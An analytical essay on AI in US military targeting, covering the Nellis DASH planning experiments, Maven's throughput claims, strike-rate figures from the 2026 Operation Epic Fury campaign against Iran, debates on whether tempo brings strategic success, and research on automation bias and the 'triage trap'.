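Timings exist for the planning step. In 2025 a US Air Force command-and-control test unit based at Nellis Air Force Base ran three short experiments in Nevada, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the third, six companies and an in-house team brought software that writes courses of action, which are plans for who does what with which aircraft and weapons. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked by hand on the same sort of problems, which included planning an airstrike,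 moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship.

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that the software produced its plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. The people typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met that standard. On its face, this is a stronger result than the Scarlet Dragon comparison because it measures both time and quality.

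Colonel John Ohlund, who led the sprint, gave many caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The most important is that the company behind the 97% had prepared the data by normalising the figures, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form its software could use. The reported minute doesn't include that work. In a war, the number of available missiles and the state of the runways would keep changing, so somebody would have to keep preparing the data.

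The people were at a disadvantage too. The organisers gave them about 20 pages of new material and an hour to solve problems that were deliberately outside their normal training. They also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they knew. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The 48% is therefore a poor guide to how an experienced staff would do on familiar work. (The software was new to the problem as well, but it doesn't get flustered, and the organisers were putting the operators under stress on purpose.)

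Neither account gives the number of plans the Air Force scored, so it's hard to judge how precise these percentages are. The reported speeds are also slightly inconsistent. Ohlund described the machines as "up to 90%" faster, which would cut 19 minutes to nearly two, but he also said they took less than one minute. He may have been using a different baseline. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so the organisers announced problems such as closed airfields manually. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the software's output "80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. A commentary in War on the Rocks uses the result to argue for smaller headquarters staffs, but agrees that experienced operators still had to catch hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some plans unworkable.

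The previous sprint, which had the narrower task of choosing an aircraft and a weapon for a given target, shows how easily latency and throughput get mixed up. Major General Robert Claude (no connection with Anthropic's model) told reporters that the software generated ten options in roughly eight seconds, while people generated three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold difference in speed. That is correct for options per second, which is a measure of throughput, but a commander waiting for the complete set would get it 120 times sooner. The remaining factor of about 3.3 comes from the software producing more options, which helps only if the commander wants them.

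According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of one company's solutions would need almost 17 hours to review them all.

The Air Force rated the software's accuracy in that sprint as on par with human performance, but Claude said the options weren't necessarily all viable. His example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* is a plan that relies on an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. A mistake like this is easy to miss, and the reviewer has to know about both the weapon and the weather to catch it. The companies had only two weeks to build their tools, and Claude expected later versions to account for such factors.

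Even if the Nellis result holds in a real headquarters, its effect on the whole chain depends on how long planning took without AI. In the worked example, cutting only the planning step, from 20 minutes to one, would reduce the total from 120 minutes to 101. Breaking Defense also reports that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan, and that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

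Deliberate targeting takes much longer. If a headquarters takes 72 hours to plan a day's flying, saving 18 minutes on one set of options shortens the process by less than half of one per cent. CSET sees an opportunity to use AI to rethink the 72-hour timeline itself, but finds that data is a bigger obstacle than software development. Much of the data the tools would need exists only at individual units, often in PowerPoint slides or in spreadsheets each unit has designed for itself. At Nellis, the successful company had dealt with this sort of problem before the timing began.

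### What Maven can process

Most claims about Maven in wartime concern throughput. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) gives figures from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on the subject. The system could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models such as Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards. The illustrative calculation of review load therefore used these two rates.

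"Process" could mean that the software listed 5,000 candidates, or that staff vetted 5,000 candidates and passed them for attack. The second would be far more impressive, but the published figure doesn't show that it happened. The figure can't mean 5,000 strikes in a day, at least in this war, because US forces took about ten days to strike their first 5,000 targets. A reader could easily take it that way, though, because Kane and Chaudhry mention it directly after the total number of strikes on Iran. They attribute the figure to Project Maven itself, and no public test supports it.

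Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described the steps Maven covers in more detail at a Palantir conference in March, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Besides combining intelligence and comparing weapons, Maven finds the friendly unit in the best position to strike and proposes a direction of attack. Commanders can then act on the target from the same screen. After a strike, the system can go through damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. On this description, Maven speeds up identification, planning and the handover between steps, and it may also help with assessment.

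Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign against Iran, said on 11 March that AI tools could turn processes that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". He didn't name the processes, but authorisation presumably isn't one of them, because he also said that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. If he is right on both points, the human step now takes a larger share of the total time, as in the worked example. No one has published how long each step took in Iran, so the size of that increase is unknown.

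### Strike rates in Operation Epic Fury

Operation Epic Fury was the US name for the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. On 2 March, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a briefing that US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Department of War's transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the operation, then published running totals. Local and regional outlets reported these totals, including WDEF in *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* and Kurdistan24 in *CENTCOM Reports Strikes on Over 5,000 Iranian Targets in First Ten Days* (2026). Israel National News' *CENTCOM commander* reported an update from Cooper, the commander. Successive editions of CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) cover later dates.

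| Time | Targets struck so far | Who gave the figure | Rough daily rate since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | More than 1,000 | Caine (Department of War) | 1,000 |
| 48 hours | More than 1,250 | CENTCOM, via WDEF | 250 |
| Under 100 hours | Nearly 2,000 | Cooper, via Israel National News | 350 |
| 10 days | More than 5,000 | CENTCOM, via Kurdistan24 | 500 |
| 12 March (day 13) | About 6,000 | CENTCOM | 330 |
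| 28 March (day 29) | More than 11,000 | CENTCOM | 310 |
| 6 April (day 38) | More than 13,000 | CENTCOM | 220 |

The daily rates are approximate because most of the totals are minimums. All the totals come from the military that carried out the strikes, and the outlets reported them without doing their own counts.

The first day was exceptional. US forces struck roughly a quarter as many new targets on the second day, and they averaged about 340 a day over the 38 days, or one every four minutes. Multiplying the first day's rate by the length of the war gives a total nearly three times too high.

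Several of the published numbers look inconsistent because they measure different things. Tollast and colleagues cite reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, which cover the United States and Israel together. Caine's figure of 1,000 covers US forces only, and he described Israel's attacks on hundreds of targets separately. Subtracting one figure from the other therefore doesn't give the number of targets American forces hit in the second half of the day. Some writers also report targets as strikes. Kane and Chaudhry write of 13,000 strikes, but CENTCOM counted 13,000 targets, and a single target may need more than one strike.

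The dates vary too. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the 13,000 targets at the one-month mark, about a week earlier than CENTCOM does. *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict* (LaPorta) reports that the Pentagon dates the end of the operation to 5 May. Spreading the 13,000 targets over that longer period lowers the average to fewer than 200 a day. The 38-day figure is a better measure of tempo because General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, gave 38 days as the length of the combat missions (News, *US airmen faced 1,200 alert conditions during Operation Epic Fury*, 2026).

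Other differences are harder to explain. Caine said on 2 March that US forces had delivered tens of thousands of pieces of ordnance in two days. A day later, Cooper gave the total as more than 2,000 munitions. One of them may have misspoken. CENTCOM counted more than 11,000 combat flights by 28 March, but A News quotes Wilsbach as giving 10,000 sorties for the whole 38 days. He may have left out the other services' aircraft.

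Claims about AI's contribution to the first day's strike rate have grown as the story has been retold. Caine credited "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against these targets and did not mention AI in that part of his briefing. Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* (2026) reports that, according to The Washington Post's sources, Maven, with Claude, suggested and ranked hundreds of targets. The Post itself attributed the 1,000 strikes partly to AI, in a line that opens Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). By August, Kane and Chaudhry were writing that Central Command had used Claude to "generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets" in the first 24 hours. Caine's account supports the claim that the military struck 1,000 targets in a day, but not that it found them in a day.

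Cooper's comparison with 2003 also suggests caution. He described the first 24 hours as nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" strikes that opened the invasion of Iraq, while Kane and Chaudhry write that the tempo more than doubled. If Cooper is right, planners in 2003 managed more than half that scale without language models. AI may account for some of the increase, but so may better weapons, more preparation and Israel's part in the attack.

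The Maven figures support the same conclusion. If the system could already process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models, the older version could have handled the first day of the war. US forces struck far fewer targets a day for the rest of the campaign. Something other than target processing must then have set the pace, perhaps the supply of aircraft and weapons, the time needed for approval, or the number of targets worth hitting.

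At 340 targets a day, the imaginary cell of 20 would have about 85 person-minutes for each target struck, but the staff would also have to spend some of that time on candidates they reject. If Maven did offer 5,000 candidates in a day and the force struck 340, the staff must have rejected, postponed or never opened more than 4,600. Calculating their workload would require the number of candidates they reviewed and the number of people reviewing them, and CENTCOM's fact sheets give neither.

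Latency matters most for dynamic targets, such as a launcher that is about to drive away. The Free Press Journal's *US Hits Over 13,000 Targets, 13 American Troops Killed In Iran War* reports Caine as saying on 8 April that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic, or a little over 100 a day. That number is a better guide than the total to what fast command systems contributed, but it depends on how "dynamic" is defined. In a briefing transcript published by Iran Watch, Hegseth calls a target dynamic if it "changes while you're in the air because of improved intelligence". This seems to include a planned target that moved a short distance after the aircraft took off, as well as one nobody had known about that morning. Caine said US forces "immediately addressed" the 4,000, but he didn't say how many minutes that took.

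## Do faster strikes produce strategic results?

The argument that tempo wins wars is easiest to accept for fleeting targets, like the 4,000 dynamic ones that Caine counted in Iran. Suppose, hypothetically, that enemy launchers stay in the open for between 10 and 30 minutes, with every duration equally likely. A force with a sensor-to-shooter timeline of 30 minutes catches none of them, one with a timeline of 20 minutes catches half, and one with a timeline of 10 minutes catches them all. A few minutes can therefore determine whether a weapon is useful. Destroying a launcher before it fires is also a benefit in itself, however the enemy government interprets the loss.

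Missile defence leaves even less time. A ballistic missile fired across the Persian Gulf lands within minutes, so a crew that waits for a minister's decision will be too late to stop it. Waiting would also gain very little, since ministers nearly always want an incoming missile shot down. The danger is that the system will misidentify its target. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, describes a 2003 incident in which a Patriot battery's automated system mistook an American F-18 for an enemy. The operators failed to correct the error, and the pilot died.

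Speed might also paralyse an opponent by causing the confusion that Boyd wanted. American doctrine uses the term "parallel operations" for striking many targets at once to produce this effect. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* (2026) gives the opening of the 1991 Gulf War as an example. Coalition aircraft hit more than 50 targets in 90 minutes and more than 150 in 24 hours, attacking the national leadership, headquarters and units in the field at the same time.

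A reputation for this kind of speed may prevent a war, because a government that expects to lose its launchers before it can use them has less to gain by attacking. The political scientist Robert Pape found something similar for wars already under way. His *Bombing to Win* (1996) covers more than 30 air campaigns. According to Just Security, the book's central finding is that denial, which means making the enemy's military plan unworkable, has a far better record than punishing the enemy, threatening worse to come or killing its leaders.

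A force can also fall behind because its rival gets faster. If the rival automates and cuts the time it takes to strike from 40 minutes to 10, artillery crews who used to have half an hour to fire and move away now have a few minutes. Even an officer who doubts that speed wins wars could believe that a force can lose by being slower than its rival. This may be the best reason to automate, but both sides can act on it at once, and the resulting pressure to strike first is also dangerous.

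### From destroyed targets to political results

These arguments show that speed helps a force to destroy things and to survive. Governments at war usually also want the opponent to accept terms it would rather refuse. For that to happen, the opponent must be unable to replace its losses, the losses must spoil its plans, and its leaders must come to prefer the terms to fighting on. Faster targeting mainly helps with the destruction.

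In the Second World War the Allies bombed Schweinfurt, whose factories made most of Germany's ball bearings, to cripple German war production. The raids did heavy damage, but the Germans had stockpiles, bought bearings abroad and redesigned machines to need fewer. According to Just Security, the strikes worked but the theory behind them was wrong. Bombing the factories faster might have left the Germans less time to adapt, but it wouldn't have destroyed the bearings they had already stockpiled.

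Speed can also undermine coercion. A threat works only while the opponent still has something to lose, and a force that hits the most valuable targets in the first hours has less left to threaten. Striking everything at once adds to the shock, but negotiators might prefer to hold some targets back as leverage. Just Security argues that the United States used up its greatest leverage on the opening night in Iran by killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, before any bargaining began. The survivors could also see from his death that the regime itself was at stake, which gave them a reason to endure almost anything.

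Shock also wears off, so forces have to be ready to exploit it. In Iraq in 2003, early attacks on the leadership and security services allowed a faster campaign against the Republican Guard, and coalition forces were in position to take advantage. Just Security accepts that the first phase of Epic Fury unfolded inside Iran's OODA loop, but finds that the United States had no follow-on operation ready to exploit the confusion.

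### Johnson on keeping AI tactical

Johnson argues that automating tactics and leaving strategy to people would do little to contain the strategic effects of AI, even if AI is good at tactics and weak at strategy. One reason is that tactical decisions have strategic consequences whether or not anyone intends them. In 1991, for example, American aircraft struck the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad and killed hundreds of civilians. The reaction led to restrictions on strikes near the city centre for the rest of the war.

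Another reason is that software shapes decisions it doesn't formally make. Johnson expects the boundary to blur between machines that analyse data and people who decide what to do about it. He cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who points out that a system has power over people when it selects what they see without showing what it left out. A general who never uses a targeting tool may still be looking at a map that such tools have filled in. Stress, bureaucratic habit and fear of a faster rival push people to rely more on such software.

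Johnson also borrows from Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents. Perrow calls a system tightly coupled when trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. A university is loosely coupled, so a bad decision in one department can go months without affecting the others. Fast software makes a chain of command more tightly coupled, so a mistake in the lower ranks reaches senior commanders sooner or provokes the enemy before they have heard about it. Johnson concludes that armed forces will need more human involvement at every level as they adopt AI.

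He overstates the case when he writes that tactical decisions "invariably" have strategic effects. Most strikes on trucks have none. Al Firdos also happened without modern AI, so his argument needs a reason why AI makes the problem worse. One possible reason is the number of targets a force can strike each day. If one target in 5,000 turns out to have serious political consequences, a force that strikes 40 targets a day will hit such a target about every four months. At the 340 a day that US forces averaged in Iran, it will hit one about every two weeks, even if each strike is as careful as before. Ministers would face these crises eight or nine times as often.

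Johnson's article is theoretical and doesn't measure how often automated tactics have had such effects. Limiting AI to tactical work could still be safer than using it everywhere, but he shows that ministers who adopt this limit shouldn't assume their own decisions will be unaffected.

### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

Johnson's boundary between analysis and decision draws on work by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they describe machine learning as a way of making prediction cheaper. Prediction here means using data to fill in missing information, even about the present, such as whether a vehicle under a tarpaulin is a launcher. Judgement means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. When something gets cheaper, demand rises for the things people use with it, as cheaper flights increase demand for hotel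 rooms. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to make judgement and good data more valuable.

The launcher shows how the two fit together. Let *p* be the probability that the vehicle is a launcher, *B* the benefit of destroying one, and *C* the cost of hitting something else. A strike is worth making if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*), provided that *B* is positive.

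If a mistake is four times as bad as a success is good, the officer should strike only when *p* is above 80%. Better software might raise *p* from 60% to 95%, and the officer would then approve a strike he would otherwise have refused. But if ceasefire talks have opened and destroying even a real launcher would wreck them, *B* is negative and the strike is a bad idea at any value of *p*. Better analysis of the vehicle can't reveal this. Somebody has to decide how much the talks matter and make sure the new value of *B* reaches the people approving strikes.

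A force that automates prediction but neglects judgement will get faster at pursuing whatever values it started with. Goldfarb and Lindsay add that opponents will learn to attack both the data and the judgement that AI depends on, by corrupting the data and by confusing or dividing the people who set the aims. They expect AI-enabled wars to bring uncertainty and argument within the armed forces rather than the quick robotic victories that some people imagine.

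The distinction between prediction and judgement is less clear at the strategic level. Judging whether a strike would wreck the talks partly means predicting how the other government would react, and AI might help with that too. If it can, some of what people now call strategic judgement will also become easier, although someone would still have to decide how much the talks matter.

### Does the OODA loop apply to strategy?

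Johnson cites critics of Boyd's loop, including James Hasik and Jim Storr, some of whom argue that it adds almost nothing beyond tactical contests such as air combat, for instance to managing nuclear brinkmanship, a civil war or an insurgency. Two fighter pilots act on the same timescale and have a clear idea of what winning is. But an insurgent can win by still being there in ten years, so it matters little how often his opponent completes the loop in that time.

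Frans Osinga, a scholar of Boyd's work, replies that such critics misread Boyd, who offered the loop as an analogy for how people and organisations adapt, not as a complete theory of strategic victory. Boyd also said that cycles take longer at higher levels of an organisation because more issues are involved, and that the faster rhythm at lower levels has to fit within the slower rhythm at higher levels, or the organisation loses cohesion. The objection therefore applies to anyone who wants a cabinet to make decisions as fast as a pilot does, but Boyd wasn't proposing that.

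Optimists about AI can answer that strategic decisions are slow partly because people read slowly. The Pentagon and some Chinese military writers expect AI to speed up orientation too. If a system processed every intercepted message overnight, ministers might learn by morning that the enemy regards a supposedly limited war as a fight for survival. Learning that quickly would be much more useful than identifying another hundred targets.

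Johnson doubts it, because wars are rare, unlike one another and full of deception, so the data is poor where the stakes are highest. He was writing in 2022 about narrow systems, and some of his categorical claims about what machines cannot do look less secure now that staff question Maven in ordinary language. His point about data has held up better. Better software also can't supply evidence that doesn't exist yet. Nobody could know for certain in the first hour whether killing Khamenei would break the Iranian government, because its surviving leaders had not yet decided what to do. AI can help interpret an opponent's response faster, but it can't make the opponent respond sooner.

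Quick and correct orientation doesn't help if leaders ignore it. According to Just Security, American military leaders anticipated that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz, the passage out of the Persian Gulf, but political decision-makers rejected the premise.

### What the Iran campaign achieved

Conditions in Operation Epic Fury were unusually good for fast strikes. US forces controlled the air almost completely and hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. But the operation's stated aims changed within two days. Hegseth's list on 2 March 2026 covered Iran's missiles and missile production, its navy and other security infrastructure, and its path to nuclear weapons, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* (2026). On 4 March the press secretary gave four aims, which the White House's *President Trump’s Clear and Unchanging Objectives Drive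 Decisive Success Against Iranian Regime* (2026) repeats: destroy Iran's missiles and missile industry, annihilate its navy, stop its proxies from destabilising the region, and guarantee that it never gets a nuclear weapon.

Iran's missile stock is the most direct test of fast targeting. *U.S. Intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*, a New York Times report carried by The Spokesman-Review in May, described classified assessments that Iran still had roughly 70% of its mobile launchers and 70% of its pre-war missiles. The assessments also found that it had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. By mid-November, US intelligence estimated that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*. Even the lower figure is more than half the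 pre-war total.

Some of those missiles may be new, since Iran can reportedly build about 50 a month. But at that rate it could have built only about 350 in seven months, so most of the stock must have survived the campaign. A former CIA analyst quoted in the same article warns that such estimates can be "extremely low confidence". The White House rejected the May assessments outright and insisted that Iran's military had been "crushed".

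A shortage of bombs, more than slow decisions, seems to explain why so much survived. i24NEWS's *US intelligence assesses Iran retains 70% of prewar missile stockpile* relays the Times' finding that planners had too few bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for possible wars with China or North Korea. They therefore tried to seal the entrances to hardened sites instead of destroying them, and the Iranians got back into most of the sites. A faster kill chain would only have used up the available bombs sooner.

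Judged by its literal aims, the campaign came closest to success against Iran's navy. A Pentagon spokesman said US forces had destroyed 92% of Iran's largest vessels, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Intelligence Suggests Iran Still Has Significant Military Power*, which relays CBS News. But officials told CBS that about 60% of the Revolutionary Guard's separate navy survived, including many of its fast-attack boats. These boats have mattered more than the large vessels, because Iran has been threatening merchant ships with small craft, mines and missiles fired from the shore. A few hits are enough to frighten shipping companies, and Iran doesn't have to match the American tempo to achieve them, since a mine can stay in the water until a ship comes near.

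The strait was open when the operation began, but on 4 December CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that Iran's top security official still refused to reopen it until the United States met seven conditions. A British naval centre had recorded at least 17 attacks on ships in November. Gulf oil exports had recovered somewhat and the White House said the shipping lanes were safe and open, but oil still cost over 30% more than before the war.

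Epic Fury was meant to leave Iran's proxies unable to destabilise the region, but they plainly still can. The Houthis, whom Iran backs in Yemen, have been at war with a Saudi-led coalition since a truce collapsed in July. CBS News' *Iran says it will use all means to end U.S. blockade* gives UN figures of more than 1,600 dead and 300,000 displaced by late November. Yemen's war is more than a decade old and has causes of its own, so blaming all of this on Epic Fury would be too simple.

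Progress on the nuclear aim is harder to judge. Israel and the United States had already destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants by bombing them in June 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors have never visited a further plant at Isfahan, and the Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) doesn't know exactly where it is.

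The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported in November that the agency also cannot locate 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. Somebody would have to find this material to guarantee that Iran will never build a bomb, though its being missing isn't evidence that Iran is building one. Aircraft can't find the uranium, and Iran has vowed not to give up "even a single particle", according to CBS News' *Iran vows not to part with "single particle of enriched nuclear material"*.

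Officials and critics describe these results very differently. At the April ceasefire, the Department of War announced that the goals "have been accomplished". Just Security's *Clausewitz on Operation Epic Fury* (2026), written in July, calls the operation "a limited military success in the service of a strategic failure". It lists the aims that officials adopted and dropped, beginning with what looked like regime change and later including reopening the strait. Iran rejected a ceasefire proposal in March, the April ceasefire settled neither the strait nor the nuclear question, and an agreement signed in June lasted about three weeks. The evidence since then mostly supports the critics, although the war isn't over.

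President Trump says he no longer needs a deal because the naval blockade of Iran is working. US Central Command has redirected 163 vessels, although about a billion dollars' worth of Iranian oil has still got through, CBS News reports. If Iran eventually gives in, the blockade will deserve much of the credit. Because a blockade works by slow, continuous pressure, that strategic success for the United States would be poor evidence for the value of striking quickly.

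### What one war can show

Epic Fury refutes the claim that tempo is enough for strategic success. US forces struck at a very high rate with little to stop them, but nine months after the war began, the United States had no settlement and had only partly achieved its stated aims. The campaign can't show that tempo was useless, however. Iran attacked Gulf states daily in the opening weeks, and it might have launched more missiles and done more damage if US forces had struck more slowly.

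It shows even less about AI. The software was used alongside years of planning, better weapons and Israeli help, and Just Security's analysis explains the disappointing result without mentioning AI. Leaders changed their aims, sent no ground force, ran short of munitions and killed Iran's leader on the first night. Any of these could have spoiled a campaign run without AI. By the same reasoning, an Iranian surrender in March wouldn't have proved that AI caused the victory.

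Comparing several wars would help, but even three American air campaigns differ in many ways. The 2003 entry for targets relies on Admiral Cooper's comparison with the first day in Iran.

| Campaign | Targets on the first day | Main aim | Ground force ready to follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | More than 150 | Drive Iraq out of Kuwait | Yes | Iraq left Kuwait |
| Iraq, 2003 | More than half the 2026 scale | Overthrow Saddam Hussein | Yes | He fell within weeks, and years of insurgency followed |
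| Iran, 2026 | More than 1,000 | Several, which changed | No | No settlement by 4 December |

The campaign with the fastest start had the least settled result, but this doesn't show that speed does harm, because the campaigns also differed in their aims and ground forces, and either could explain the pattern. A useful comparison would need many campaigns with similar aims, opponents and forces but different tempos, and there probably haven't been enough of them. Somebody would also have to define success before the fighting, for example by replacing "destroy the missiles" with "leave Iran with fewer than a fifth of its missiles a year later".

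Researchers could learn more about AI from differences within one war. If some headquarters had the software and others didn't, or if it failed for a few days, they could compare how many launchers escaped and how many missiles the enemy fired with and without it. This would measure AI's effect on the fighting fairly well but reveal little about its effect on the settlement, because each war has only one settlement.

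A large set of wargames may be the best available way to test whether faster strikes produce strategic results. Organisers could randomly assign teams of officers and officials fast or slow targeting software and, separately, a worked-out plan for ending the war or just a list of targets. Human opponents would be free to close a strait. If fast teams did better only when they also had a plan, that would suggest that speed makes a strategy more effective but can't replace one. If they did better without a plan too, the case for speed would be much stronger than the Iran campaign makes it look. However, the players would know that nobody was going to die, and those playing the Iranian government might give up sooner than the real one has.

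## What does speed do to a commander's judgement?

When a headquarters makes decisions faster, its officers may check each target less, trust their software too much, or never see options that the software left out. These problems have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with the others, but accounts of targeting accidents often group them together as "over-reliance on AI".

Suppose software labels a truck as a missile launcher and recommends a strike. A drone image from ten minutes earlier shows farm workers loading the truck with crates. One officer has forty more targets to approve and doesn't open the image. Another officer opens it, sees the crates and approves the strike anyway, because the software is usually right. The second officer shows automation bias, and extra time might not have helped. A third officer never sees the image, because the software ranked it as unimportant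 and kept it off the screen.

Failing to open the image is mainly a workload problem. A headquarters can ease it by adding staff or approving fewer strikes. The problem would exist even if people had written all the recommendations. The other two problems have more to do with the software.

### The triage trap

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) gives a name to the case of the missing image. He is a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports the military's special operations command. In a triage trap, software filters the options before the commander has weighed any of them. The system shows a single "best" target, and the commander can only approve or reject it. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which the officer can see the alternatives on the screen but gives them too little weight.

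Training officers to be sceptical won't be enough, since they can't be sceptical about something they haven't seen. Mission command doesn't solve the problem either, because it settles who may decide but assumes that this person can see the choices. Talbert blames institutions more than software. If a service rewards tempo and never deliberation, its staff will set up their tools to produce one answer quickly. He proposes several safeguards, such as making reviewers record a judgement before they see the software's confidence score.

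Filtering is much older than AI. Junior analysts have always chosen which images to pass up the chain, because a general who looked at every one would have no time to make decisions. But a general can ask an analyst what she left out, and two analysts will usually leave out different things. If every headquarters uses the same software, they may all miss the same things.

Talbert illustrates the trap with a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's AI was monitoring a hotel's cameras when a man from the other team left by a side exit, with his head down and in a simple disguise. The software ranked that camera below better matches from elsewhere. When another sensor suggested that the man had gone, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised him by his uneven walk. The analyst found what the software had ranked low only because there was a second clue and enough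 time to follow it up. Talbert doesn't present the story as proof, and he has no figures for how often this happens.

He also mentions reports that Israeli operators spent very little time reviewing targets proposed by a system called Lavender, but notes that these reports are politically contested. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They read the results as reflecting how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had agreed to accept. That level of uncertainty would have been a policy decision by senior officers, and slowing down the operators would not have changed it.

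### The Patriot shootdowns

Automation bias in combat predates modern AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence crews trusted the system's automated threat classifications over human observations that contradicted them. According to Talbert, this contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft, including an American F-18 whose pilot died. Patriot's software followed fixed rules and was less autonomous than today's systems.

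The crews had access to the contradicting evidence, so this wasn't a triage trap. It wasn't simple carelessness either, because missile defence leaves a crew very little time to investigate, and trusting the classification was probably right most of the time. Reliance becomes a bias only when people check less than the system's accuracy and the stakes warrant, which is hard to judge from inside the vehicle.

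Better software may not solve this. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system is wrong about 10 targets in every 100 and its users catch eight of those errors, so two get through. Its makers then improve it until it is wrong about only two in 100. If the users have stopped checking by then, two errors still get through, even though the system makes a fifth as many.

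### The West Point experiment

Most research on automation bias has involved civilians. Kahn and colleagues describe their study, published in May 2026, as the first direct experimental evidence from a military population. A year earlier, they had emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had done the same exercise in 2022 as part of a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. This comparison group was limited to people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

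Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of ten or seven seconds. In most of these rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had supposedly completed extensive testing, and whether it was right. They measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, where a careful participant could see that the advice was wrong.

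| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516 trials) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592 trials) |
| Estimated chance of this when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public did. The estimates in the third row adjust for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it, so the gap isn't simply due to the cadets being better at recognising aircraft. The public needed more help, since their 52% is roughly what guessing between two answers would produce.

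The last row is probably poor evidence that future officers distrust good software. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, gives about 524 trials, which is almost exactly the number they report. The same calculation also matches the figure for the public. Kahn and colleagues therefore seem to have included every easier round with AI advice. If so, the people who "rejected" correct advice include all those who were already right and had nothing to change.

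The difference in automation bias is more convincing, but the cadets' result rests on only 20 mistakes. The two groups also differ in nationality, in how they joined the study and in whether they took part before or after ChatGPT made AI familiar. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training helps to explain the gap, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The academy may also attract people who are harder to sway. The cadets' result may not apply to commanders, who have more experience but may also have superiors pressing them to deliver a target list by a deadline.

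Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had completed extensive testing, and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was human. Kahn and colleagues see this as good calibration, but that requires testing to predict accuracy, and in the experiment accuracy was random. An officer receives a similar signal when his service installs a system in every headquarters, whether or not anyone has tested the system on the kind of target in front of him.

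The earlier, larger study of the 9,000 adults found that people who knew a little about AI tended to be overconfident in it, while those who knew more were better calibrated. This fits the West Point result, since the cadets knew more about AI than the public did. Lyell and Coiera's finding is harder to test in ten rounds, because nobody has time to grow complacent, as an officer might after seeing 3,000 correct recommendations in a row.

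The experiment also tested only errors of commission, in which someone acts on bad advice. It gave participants no chance to make errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. If accounts from inside the Pentagon are right, officers made an error of this second kind before the deadliest strike of the war in Iran.

### The Minab school strike

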